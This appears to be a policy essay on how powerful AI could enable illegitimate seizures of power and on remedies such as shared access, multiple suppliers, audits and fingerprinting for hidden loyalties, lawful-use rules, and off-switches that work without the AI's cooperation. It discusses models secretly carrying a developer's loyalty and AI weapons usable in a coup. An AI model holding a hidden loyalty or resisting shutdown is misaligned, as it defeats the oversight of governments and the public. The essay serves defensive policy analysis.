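This is a good argument for using AI in government, but not for letting AI make decisions that no one else can examine. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that rapidly replacing civil servants puts at risk their duty to give reasons and answer for their decisions. Because algorithms work from statistical patterns, they can mishandle unusual cases. They can also make it unclear who is responsible. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that an algorithm with wide latitude is faster and covers more cases. It also leaves fewer people to notice its mistakes. A tax office could use AI to find fraud and still have an official sign each decision, though it would give up some of the speed.

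### Proposed remedies and their costs

Forethought recommends sharing powerful AI with several groups so that they can check one another. Most people should be able to use models that are good at strategy. Models that are good at hacking should go first to those who defend important systems, and several government bodies should oversee models that can design weapons. Legislators from all the major parties should know what the best models can do. Wider access raises the risk of leaks and misuse, since every additional user might pass on something dangerous. But expanding access from one group to three removes most of the danger of exclusive access and adds much less risk of misuse than a public release would.

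Anthropic's agreement to supply AI to all three branches of the US government gave Congress and the courts only a weak form of independent access, because it ran through the president's purchasing agency. To be independent, they would need their own computers as well as their own contracts.

Buying from several suppliers protects a government if one of them has hidden a loyalty in its model. It also means vetting and connecting each system separately, and using some that are worse than the best one available. The Pentagon now deals with several AI companies, and the Emirates have 17 partners. But several contracts may not mean several models, because a cloud company may run another developer's model. Forethought similarly warns that if several manufacturers all use the same company's AI to design their military robots, that company might be able to compromise all of the robots.

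Audits for hidden loyalties require unusually deep access. Auditors should see the inside of the model, its training data, the code and preferably the records of how engineers changed that code. Companies will worry about their secrets, and the checks would slow down research. An easy measure is to calculate a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and store it in several places, so that anyone can later check whether the model has been altered. The fingerprint doesn't reveal a loyalty that was there from the start. Existing outside reviews are mostly voluntary and cover other things. For example, METR's review of Anthropic measured the speed of the company's research.

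Rules on lawful use are the remedy closest to being in force. Under Anthropic's published constitution, its Claude models should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution covers the company's general models but not some specialized ones, and the company can rewrite it. American agencies also have to take extra precautions with some uses of AI, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised in August 2026 that AI which helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't one of them. Officials can therefore weaken such a rule by reinterpreting it, without going through Congress.

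Forethought suggests that no single person should control enough AI weapons to stage a coup. Large military operations could require approval from several officers, and perhaps a court could veto them. More tentatively, it suggests a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and off-switches that work without the AI's cooperation. Generals will object that extra approvals take time in a war, and an off-switch is an obvious target for enemy hackers. A ban on domestic use would hamper an army much less, since it could still use the weapons abroad.

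A determined ruler could repeal many of these protections. Forethought replies that removing some of them would require other people's consent, and that many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity. This reply seems right for a cautious executive, but less so for a president who already controls the legislature.

Hadshar warns that remedies can also backfire. If officials get more power over AI companies, executives will find it harder to seize power, but the officials may find it easier. Publicity about the danger might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or lead them to do it because they expect somebody else to. Sharing oversight among the executive, the legislature and the courts reduces the risk from officials, but the legislature and the courts have to prepare early. Vetting an AI supplier for secret work can take more than a year,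 as it did with Anthropic, so a court that starts looking for an independent supplier during a constitutional crisis will probably be too late.
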